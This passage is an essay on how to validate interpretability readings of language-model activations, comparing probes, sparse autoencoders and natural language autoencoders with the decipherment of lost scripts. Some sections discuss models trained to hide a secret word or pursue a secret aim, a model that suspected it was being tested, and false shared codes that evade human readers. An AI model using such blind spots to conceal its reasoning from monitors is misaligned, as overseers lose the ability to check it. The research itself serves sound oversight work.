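# How to check that a reading of an AI model's internal representations is correct

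## What is a reading of a model's internal state, and how can it be wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. It does this by computing with numbers, which can carry information that the output never shows, such as an estimate of who the user is or whether the conversation is a test. Researchers have built several methods that turn these numbers into words. A reading is a statement produced by such a method, and it makes a claim in human language about what some of the numbers represent. Developers already act on readings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But researchers have no set of correct answers to check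 a reading against, and a false reading can sound as sensible as a true one.

People who decipher lost scripts have faced the same problem for two centuries, since nobody alive could read the texts they were interpreting. Some of their readings held up and others proved wrong, so we can learn from their record which kinds of evidence deserve trust.

### Activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model combines the vector at each position with information from earlier positions and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, it converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position while the model processes an input. *Designing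 a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a Llama-2-Chat model in which each activation has 5,120 numbers.

A user might write, "My patient's potassium came back at 6.8. How much calcium gluconate should I give?" In the early layers, the activation at "patient" represents little beyond the word itself. In later layers, the activation at the final question mark may represent the medical topic, the urgency, the form the answer should take, and perhaps the user's likely profession.

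No engineer decided what the numbers inside a model would represent. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern the arithmetic in each layer, to improve its predictions, and it can produce any internal code that predicts well. The same design, trained again from a different random start, gives different numbers for the same sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting a model to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The engineer sees the contents of memory without the variable names, and has to decide where one variable stops and the next begins before working out what each represents. What a variable represents depends on how operations elsewhere in the program use it.

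Even the division into parts is harder in a neural network, because a single number in the vector often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its vectors have numbers by giving each feature a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the whole vector. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

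### Three kinds of decoder

A decoder is any method that produces readings from activations. The three main kinds differ most in where their words come from.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict one property. Chen and colleagues appended the sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to conversations, took the activation at the last token, and trained a probe for each possible answer. Each probe multiplies the activation's 5,120 numbers by learned weights, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 for an answer such as "university-educated". Researchers choose the labels before training, so a probe can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for and could label well.

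A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that learns, without labels, to approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which may hold millions of entries. It represents the activation x as x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction in the dictionary and nearly all the strengths a are zero. The result is a short list of active features, identified at first only by number. A person or another language model then names each feature by reading the passages on which it was most active. If these are all clinical notes, for example, the label might be "medical professional". Sharkey and colleagues warn that labellers may project human concepts onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones. They cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the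 passages came from.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it. Typically, researchers give it a prompt with a gap and insert the activation where the vector for a word would normally go. Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, can do this with an ordinary copy of the model under study. Later methods train the verbalizer: activation oracles learn to answer questions about activations, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls verbalizers a growing family, which now includes a shared decoder that adapters fit to several different models. The descriptions are free prose, and their wording comes from what the verbalizer learned in its own training. In Anthropic's NLAs, the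 verbalizer first learned to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that the style of those summaries persists through the later training.

### Four errors

Suppose that a decoder, given an activation from the potassium question, returns the reading "the model thinks the user is a doctor". Here "thinks" is shorthand for the claim that the activation carries the information that the user is a doctor, and that the model's later computation uses this information. The reading could be true even if a nurse sent the message, so the user's actual profession does not settle whether it is correct. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that such a reading is about who the model believes the user to be, for which no outside ground truth exists.

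A reading can be false because the model never computed the information it reports. For example, an activation might hold "patient", "potassium" and "calcium gluconate", but nothing about who wrote them. A verbalizer can recover these words from the activation, infer from its own knowledge of hospitals that doctors ask such questions, and include this in its description as if it came from the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the most worrying possibility for their own method.

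*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a high score on questions used in earlier evaluations is no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activation beyond the input text. Using these questions, such as which currency a country uses, the paper compared a trained verbalizer that received activations with the same base model given only the input text. Both averaged 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B, while on Ministral 8B the text alone did better, 0.68 against 0.61. In a further test, the verbalizer had information that the target model lacked, and it made up answers from that information.

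Probes are much less able to produce invented details, but their scores can mislead in a similar way. Chen and colleagues reported probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes' accuracy rose with layer depth, which they took as a sign that the probes were detecting more than the raw text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on counts of short word sequences in the same conversations, with no access to the model. It scored 0.92 to 0.98, and the published probes, at 0.94 to 0.98, all fell within its margin of error. The conversations were role-plays whose wording revealed the attribute, so a probe had almost no room to score higher than the text classifier. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user internally.

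The opposite mistake is to conclude that an activation doesn't represent something, such as a doctor, because a decoder doesn't mention it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of a model to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained activation oracles on those copies. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy that hid that same word named it only 35% of the time, although a probe could still find the word inside the oracle.

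A model can also encode information without using it. The activation may encode "doctor", and a probe may find it reliably, while the model gives this user the same dose and warnings it would give anyone. Probes detect correlation, so Sharkey and colleagues advise treating probe results as hypotheses about what a model uses. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gendered language in prompts, compared prompts signed with a woman's name to prompts signed with a man's. A probe identified the gender of the name with an accuracy of up to 0.717 (chance is 0.5), yet the names had no effect on the model's outputs. The names might matter for other prompts, but an auditor who had only the probe result would have reported a bias that the outputs did not show. To expose this error, an auditor has to intervene by changing the activation while the model runs and observing what the model then does.

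Verbalizers are especially prone to getting the theme right and the details wrong. In the running example, the description might identify the user as a cardiologist in Leeds with a patient on dialysis, when the message mentions no city, specialty or dialysis. A specific claim that is false, even if plausible, is called a confabulation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly concerned a person's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

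Lek and colleagues also had a language model split the descriptions from four released NLAs into single claims and check each one against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. A second judge, which saw only the description, still correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text such as its topic, sentiment and tense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that NLA output is more reliable on themes than on details, and they recommend reading it for its themes.

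The count of unsupported claims may include some that are correct, because the judge compared claims only with the text and had no access to what the model computed. For example, the potassium message doesn't say or strictly imply that the user is a doctor, so the judge could mark "The user is a doctor" as unsupported even if the model had drawn that conclusion. The check works well for invented names, but it can't distinguish correct claims about a model's inferences from confabulated ones, and claims about inferences are what make readings worth having.

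Finally, a reading may fit only examples like those it was made from. A researcher who trains a "doctor" probe on conversations that open with "I am a doctor" may get a detector for that sentence. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on users' introductions of themselves, with and without explicit demographic statements, and reached 100% accuracy. Holmov and colleagues retested the approach on three models. They prefixed ordinary tasks with explicit statements about the user, trained probes on the resulting activations, and scored them by macro-F1, which weights every category equally and reaches 1 for perfect prediction. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on more examples of the same construction, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to match the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. Probes trained on the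 natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 there, so the information was available, but the probes built from explicit statements had learned something else, which the first test did not show.

### Script, language and sign value

A script is a set of written signs with rules for using them, while a language is a system of words and grammar. A language can change scripts and remain the same language, as Turkish did when it moved from the Arabic script to the Latin one in 1928. Different languages can also share a script, as Turkish, English and Vietnamese now do.

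Deciphering a script first means assigning sign values, which are the sounds or meanings the decipherer assigns to individual signs. Anyone can then apply a full table of these values to the next inscription. Translating is a separate job that requires knowledge of the language. For example, scholars can read Etruscan inscriptions aloud with fair confidence because the alphabet derives from the Greek one, but much of the longer texts remains obscure because the language has no well-understood relative.

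Sign values are also easier to refute than translations, because a sign's value has to work wherever the sign occurs, while a translator can adjust the sense of a doubtful word to suit each passage. Anyone can test an SAE label in the same way as a sign value. If feature 48,213 means "medical professional", it should be active on texts about medical professionals and inactive elsewhere. A verbalizer produces the equivalent of a translation without first assigning sign values. A sceptic can ask a decipherer which sign supports a given word, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the verbalizer's description.

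### How far the comparison goes

In both fields the interpreter has too much freedom. A determined decipherer can extract a message in almost any language from a short inscription with no fixed sign values. A probe can fit accidental patterns because each activation contains thousands of numbers, and Sharkey and colleagues note that people find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Three of the four errors have close counterparts in decipherment. A decipherer may read ornament as writing, correctly recognise a list of offerings but invent the names on it, or settle on sign values that produce nonsense when applied to the next tablet. Idle information has no real counterpart, because an inscription has no later behaviour that the information could affect.

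People interpreting a model have advantages that no epigrapher has had. They can run the model again on the same input, or change one word, for example by replacing "patient" with "dog" in the potassium question to see whether "doctor" changes to "vet". They can also alter the activation itself. They can generate as much new material as they can process, while the student of a dead script must wait for someone to dig up another tablet. They also know exactly what text the model was processing, which is more context than most inscriptions come with. As Olah's comparison implies, the meaning of an activation lies in what later operations do with it, and interpreters can still observe those operations, whereas the people who could read a lost script are dead.

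In other ways, activations are harder to read than an undeciphered script. Scribes wrote for other people. They used distinct signs, followed conventions a pupil could learn, and wrote about things their language had words for. An activation is used only by the later layers of the same model. It superimposes many features in one vector, and nothing in training pushes the code towards being legible.

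Each new model also encodes information in its own way, though perhaps not an entirely different one. Holmov and colleagues fitted a single rotation between the internal user descriptions of two separately trained models and used it to transfer descriptions from one to the other. When the models had held different beliefs about the user, the transfer changed the receiving model's belief to match the other's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

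Most importantly, a decipherer can assume that an inscription records something a person once meant, but a model may have features that humans do not understand. Olah points out that defining a feature as a property people can put into words excludes such features. A decoder that must answer in English will produce English even for them.

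## Can a fluent decoder supply the meaning itself?

In the 1650s Athanasius Kircher, a Jesuit scholar in Rome, published *Egyptian Oedipus*, in which he claimed to have deciphered the hieroglyphs. *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx* (Stolzenberg, 2013) recounts that the book took him more than two decades and that he was badly wrong. One of its examples is an obelisk that Ramesses II erected at Heliopolis in the thirteenth century BC. Egyptologists read the inscription as a list of royal names and titles, among them "strong bull, beloved of Maat". Kircher scoffed at the idea that obelisks recorded anything so mundane. His translation of the same signs begins, "Supramundane Osiris, concealed in the center of eternity, flows down".

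Kircher's translations read well because he supplied their content himself, which his method easily allowed, drawing on Greek mythology, kabbalah, astrology and Pythagorean mathematics. Eco (1995), in *Kircher's Egyptology*, describes Kircher's pages of mystical commentary on the many properties of a single sign, a lion he called Mophtha. Jean-François Champollion, who deciphered hieroglyphs in the nineteenth century, read the lion as the letter L. Kircher translated part of another obelisk as a long argument about winning the favour of Osiris and the Nile through sacred ceremonies. Egyptologists now read that part as the name of the pharaoh Apries.

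He even appeared to pass a test. The obelisk that now stands in the Piazza Navona was incomplete when he began to study it, and he filled the gaps with the signs he thought would fit. He reported that when the missing pieces turned up, they bore exactly those signs. But the inscriptions repeated from one side of the obelisk to another, so he could restore a missing sign without understanding any of the signs. Researchers use a similar test for natural language autoencoders, judging a description by how well a second model can rebuild the original activation from it.

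### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA has two models, a verbalizer that writes a description of an activation and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study (the target). Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the verbalizer is paired with a reconstructor because there are no correct answers to check a description against. The company therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

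Suppose the target has just read the potassium question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the activation h at one position, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescale it to length 1. They multiply h by a constant and insert it into the gap in a fixed prompt that asks the verbalizer for the content of a vector. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, then reads those snippets inside another fixed prompt, without access to h or the potassium question. The researchers apply a learned matrix and a learned shift to the reconstructor's activation at the last token to get the reconstruction ĥ.

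Training tries to make ĥ match h. The loss is the average squared distance between them over a large collection of activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The fraction of variance explained compares this loss with the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

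An untrained copy of the target makes a poor verbalizer. It has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of ordinary text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage about a 1519 purge at the Korean court that breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon", Claude's list includes the need to complete the dynasty's name and the style of a formal chronicle. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's list from the target's activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This stage typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

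Claude writes these lists without access to the target's activations. It guesses from the text what a model reading it would be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces biases that they did not study carefully.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no more summaries. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that give a smaller error, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A KL penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it would have made right after the warm start. By the end, the NLAs in the paper reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google,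 reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### What the training rewards

This procedure does not check whether the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their objective does not require the text to be readable or to be related in meaning to what the activation contains. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start makes the descriptions fluent English, and the KL penalty helps keep them that way.

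The reconstructor needs enough information to tell one activation from another. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can provide this and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the list is enough to locate the activation, the claim could be false or missing and the reconstruction would be just as good. If the claim does change the reconstruction, the verbalizer's score depends on where the vector moves, not on whether the claim is true.

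This argument concerns an extreme case, and real training may reward true claims more. If the target forms different activations for doctors and for nurses, a verbalizer that writes "doctor" in the right cases gives the reconstructor useful information and earns a better score. But the two models learn together, so "doctor" would help just as much if the verbalizer wrote it for every urgent question and the reconstructor learned to read it that way.

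True statements can also go unrewarded, as Lek and colleagues show with a derivation. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between an activation h and a guess u is 2 − 2(h·u). If a description fits several activations whose average is μ, the expected error is 2 − 2(μ·u). This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, where it equals 2 − 2‖μ‖, so the best possible score depends only on μ. For example, if four equally likely activations point left, right, up and down, the description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, so the expected error is still 2, the same as with no description.

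### How often the descriptions are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the NLA's descriptions into claims and check each against the passage. The passages supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, the NLA correctly described one passage as being about Korean historical records, but also named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

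The researchers then looked for signs to help a reader pick out the true claims. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence helps weed out one-off inventions, such as a city that appears in a single description of the potassium question. Recurrence is weaker evidence for an inference like "the user is a doctor", because neighbouring activations come from the same passage and pass through the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer is likely to produce a guess at one token, it may well be likely to produce the same guess at the next.

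In another experiment, the researchers used the reconstructor to check individual claims by deleting them one at a time from a description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld think this ordering counts against the method, because a false claim helps more when it is closer to the subject, and reconstruction requires only that closeness. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about the model's thinking.

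In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in the descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. He replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative, such as "surgeon" for "cardiologist", and left the rest of the description unchanged. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction when changed. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time, so the true share of claims that matter to the score may be higher, but it is probably still small. The reconstructions held up when Dingeto paraphrased the whole description but collapsed when he masked its content words.

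He also trained probes on the same activations, and they were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If the activation lacks most of the details, a verbalizer that includes them must get them from somewhere else. This would explain why NLAs do so much better on themes than on specifics.

The rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs stayed roughly flat with more training, even though true claims help the reconstructor more on average. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. The index rose along with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

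The descriptions became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They gave a judge the description of one passage or the other and asked who had lent the book. During the first few hundred updates, the gap between the right description and the wrong one roughly doubled. So a description can carry more information about its activation while also containing more falsehoods, which is evidence against the idea that a rising score means a more truthful reader.

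### Hidden codes

If false words help the reconstructor, they may be working as a code that the two models share but a human reader can't see. To look for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the snippets in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the information lay in word order or odd phrasing, these changes should have destroyed it. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much further when they removed contradictions or condensed a description to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

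These results make a code in the wording unlikely, but they don't rule out a code in the claims. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "the user lives in Leeds" for questions about dosage. A French translation would still mention Leeds, and the reconstructor could still decode it as dosage.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in a toy system. He generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates with slots, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. One code used a slot whose value the target had not yet read, so the statement could only have been a guess. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, most of the dependence on false statements disappeared, but the true statements still helped reconstruction. He did not find such codes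 in the released Qwen NLA, where the main problem was that the activations lacked the details.

### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start teaches the verbalizer what descriptions look like, so it matters how much of the final text comes from Claude's guesses. In the summer of 2026, researchers retrained the Qwen2.5-7B NLA with Anthropic's published code, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start. With Claude's usual descriptions, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

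In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. They chose a cause that nobody holds today so that no one could suggest the model believed in it. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with the sentence. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, removed it completely. The researchers then made the bias harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, using devices such as similes about its merchants. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. By the end, 2 in 1,000 did. Neither expressed affection for the city, and one example was about Carthage College.

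The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, so the verbalizer scores better if it uses the space for words that vary with the activation. This counts in favour of NLAs, because training can remove text that an interpreter adds by default, provided the text doesn't help tell activations apart.

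False statements about the passage, however, can vary from one passage to the next. For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out the most important features of each passage and then write something related to them but entirely false. Given a notice for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the false-start version had an FVE of only 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal version. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap, and it finished at 0.68 against 0.70 for the normal version.

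It did so without learning to describe the text correctly. The researchers ran both versions on 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the passage. Here is how the two compare:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
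| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

99.3% of the false-start version's claims were implausible, but its reconstructions were almost as good as the normal version's. The normal version lost nearly two-thirds of its plausible claims during the training that improved its score.

The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that a small amount of accurate text may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the released NLAs write three paragraphs, with the wider context in the first two and the token itself in the third. Earlier work had found that removing the third paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. When the researchers trained a version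 on the last paragraph alone, it reached 0.67.

The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. Claude makes different false statements about a textile workshop than about Beethoven, and a reconstructor can learn which statements go with which passage. The false statements would then serve as a label for the passage. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

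Qwen2.5-7B is a small and rather old model, and the researchers used 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. The smaller dataset probably isn't the main reason for the false claims, because Anthropic's released NLA for the same model had the highest rate of unsupported claims in Lek and colleagues' count. Its rate was 93%, close to the 92.4% implausible in the normal version here. The size of the model may matter more. The NLAs for models of 27 and 70 billion parameters had the lowest rate, 76%, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 gets most of its themes right, even though its FVE is only 0.61, lower than either of the Qwen versions. It isn't known whether a false start would do as much harm in a model of that size.

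### What a good reconstruction is worth

A high FVE shows that the description contains information about the activation, because the reconstructor has only the description to work from. A verbalizer that ignored its input could not score above zero. If the score also survives paraphrase and translation, most of that information is probably in the text's meaning rather than its wording. Kircher's translations would have failed a reconstruction test, because nobody could have recovered the right hieroglyphs from them.

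But the score measures the whole description, so it doesn't show which sentences contributed to it, and the false-start experiment shows that hardly any of them have to be true. The unexplained 20% to 40% of the variance may also include what an auditor is looking for. Anthropic's announcement advises confirming findings by other means, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so in their case studies, which include a model that switched languages and one that suspected it was being tested. They also edited descriptions and used the difference to steer the model, which gives a kind of evidence that the FVE cannot provide.

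Several researchers have tried changing the reward. *Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* (2026) added a bonus for names that occur in the source text. In the one model it studied, the verbalizer wrote fewer false names and the reconstructions stayed as good, which is further evidence that reconstruction quality doesn't depend on whether the names are right. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that starts from a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to clean it up. In the example of the four directions, the word "horizontal" can then increase the reward. On Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% under the usual training, and the descriptions remained about as informative.

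However, Lek and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement with the text would bias descriptions away from information that is in the activation but not in the text. A verbalizer trained this way would learn not to write "the user is a doctor" unless that was in the message, even if the target model had inferred it.

### Does the verbalizer need the activation?

An auditor already has the text that the model read, so a reading is worth having only if it adds something to that text. Li and colleagues call this privileged information, meaning knowledge that can be got from the model's internal state but not from its input. In their comparison with a text-only baseline, the same model did as well or better without any activations, which showed that the usual test questions don't require privileged information. They then asked how verbalizers could be getting the answers, studying Patchscopes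 and a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations.

A verbalizer may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that. To test whether this would be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from a whole layer's activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model. On questions about countries' currencies, the language model scored 0.82, against 0.79 for the trained verbalizer. It also matched the verbalizer on which company makes a product (0.68 against 0.67), but did somewhat worse on athletes' sports and positions. A verbalizer could therefore score well on such questions by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

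For a stricter test, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target had learned and the verbalizer had not. They invented people, gave each one attributes such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes suited the names, so a person's name was a clue to their country, and the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it had been guessing from the names. In the third version, they made up both the names and the attributes, and neither verbalizer got a single answer right, although separate tests confirmed that the target had learned the facts.

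Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the made-up people. Its accuracy across the six attributes ranged from 15% to 33% with a target that was also trained on them, and from 12% to 45% with a target that was not. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers would be right by chance. But the verbalizer did not do much worse with the second target, as it should have if it were reading the information from the target.

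The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly question-and-answer tasks, and they did not include NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give reasons to expect NLAs to do better. An NLA isn't given a question such as "Is the user Russian?", which suggests an answer. It also receives only one activation, and they speculate that this leaves it less material for making its own inferences. But an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, with the same knowledge, so it is harder to tell which model's knowledge a description reflects. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all of their informativeness tests.

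Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made the comparison directly in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, and included NLAs. They collected surprising things that models did in ordinary conversations and measured which changes to the prompt made them stop. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change would affect the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder as well. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied.

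NLAs have done better when a model has been trained to conceal information. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a secret aim, and automated auditors with an NLA found the aim 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The model's activations contained information that was missing from its conversations, and the NLA recovered some of it. In the everyday cases, Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were also visible in the transcript. When that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, the descriptions said so in only 0.6% of cases.

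## What does a known translation prove?

A bilingual text gives a decipherer a translation that somebody else wrote, which Kircher never had. French soldiers found the most famous example, the Rosetta Stone, in the Nile delta in 1799. It carries a decree that Egyptian priests issued in 196 BC in honour of Ptolemy V, written in hieroglyphs, in Demotic (a cursive Egyptian script) and in Greek, which scholars could already read.

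The Greek gave them the meaning of the decree, but they still had to work out which hieroglyphs went with which words. Champollion counted 1,419 hieroglyphic signs but only 486 Greek words, so there were far too many signs for each to be a word. He made progress with names, which ought to sound alike in both languages. Egyptian scribes drew an oval ring around royal names, and the only such name on the surviving part of the stone was Ptolemy's. Champollion compared it with a ring on an obelisk from Philae, whose base had a Greek inscription naming Cleopatra. If the first ring spelled "Ptolmys", its signs for P, O and L should be the fifth, fourth and second signs of "Cleopatra", and they were. The T didn't match, so he had to suppose that the Egyptians had two signs for that sound, much as English has C and K.

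He needed the second inscription because a single bilingual text leaves a lot of room for error. Thomas Young, an English physician, had worked from the same stone and correctly identified several signs in Ptolemy's name, but he wrongly believed that the Egyptians spelled by sound mainly when they wrote foreign names.

### Bilinguals found afterwards

A known translation is a much stronger test of a decipherment when it is found after the decipherment was made. Champollion died in 1832, so he could not have fitted his sign values to the Canopus Decree, which Richard Lepsius found at Tanis in 1866. This priestly decree of 238 BC is written in the same three scripts as the Rosetta Stone, and its hieroglyphic text is nearly complete. Egyptologists translated the hieroglyphs and found that the result agreed with the Greek. The decree also contains specific details, such as an extra day every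 fourth year and honours for a princess who had died young, which someone guessing at general religious themes would not have produced.

A known translation also tested scholars' readings of Anatolian hieroglyphs, which record Luwian, a relative of Hittite. By the 1930s several scholars had worked out values for many signs without a long bilingual text. In 1946 Helmuth Bossert found one at Karatepe in southern Turkey, where a local ruler in the eighth century BC had left the same long inscription in Luwian and Phoenician. It broadly confirmed the earlier work, but several common signs kept the wrong values until David Hawkins, Anna Morpurgo Davies and Günter Neumann corrected them in 1973. The Phoenician text showed scholars what a Luwian word meant but didn't settle how it sounded.

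Anthropic made a similar find during its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such transcripts, each with a different language. Well before the model switched, the descriptions mentioned the language it was about to use, and they hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This supports their explanation of the behaviour, though less directly than the Canopus Decree supported Champollion. These examples probably caused the switch, but an activation could have represented "Russian" for other reasons.

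### Landa's alphabet

A bilingual text can also mislead. In the 1560s Diego de Landa, a Franciscan friar in Yucatán, wrote an account of the Maya that included what he took to be their alphabet. He had apparently said the names of the Spanish letters aloud while a Maya scribe wrote a sign for each. After a copy of the account was found in 1862, scholars used the alphabet to read Maya books letter by letter and produced nonsense. Many later specialists dismissed it as a misunderstanding.

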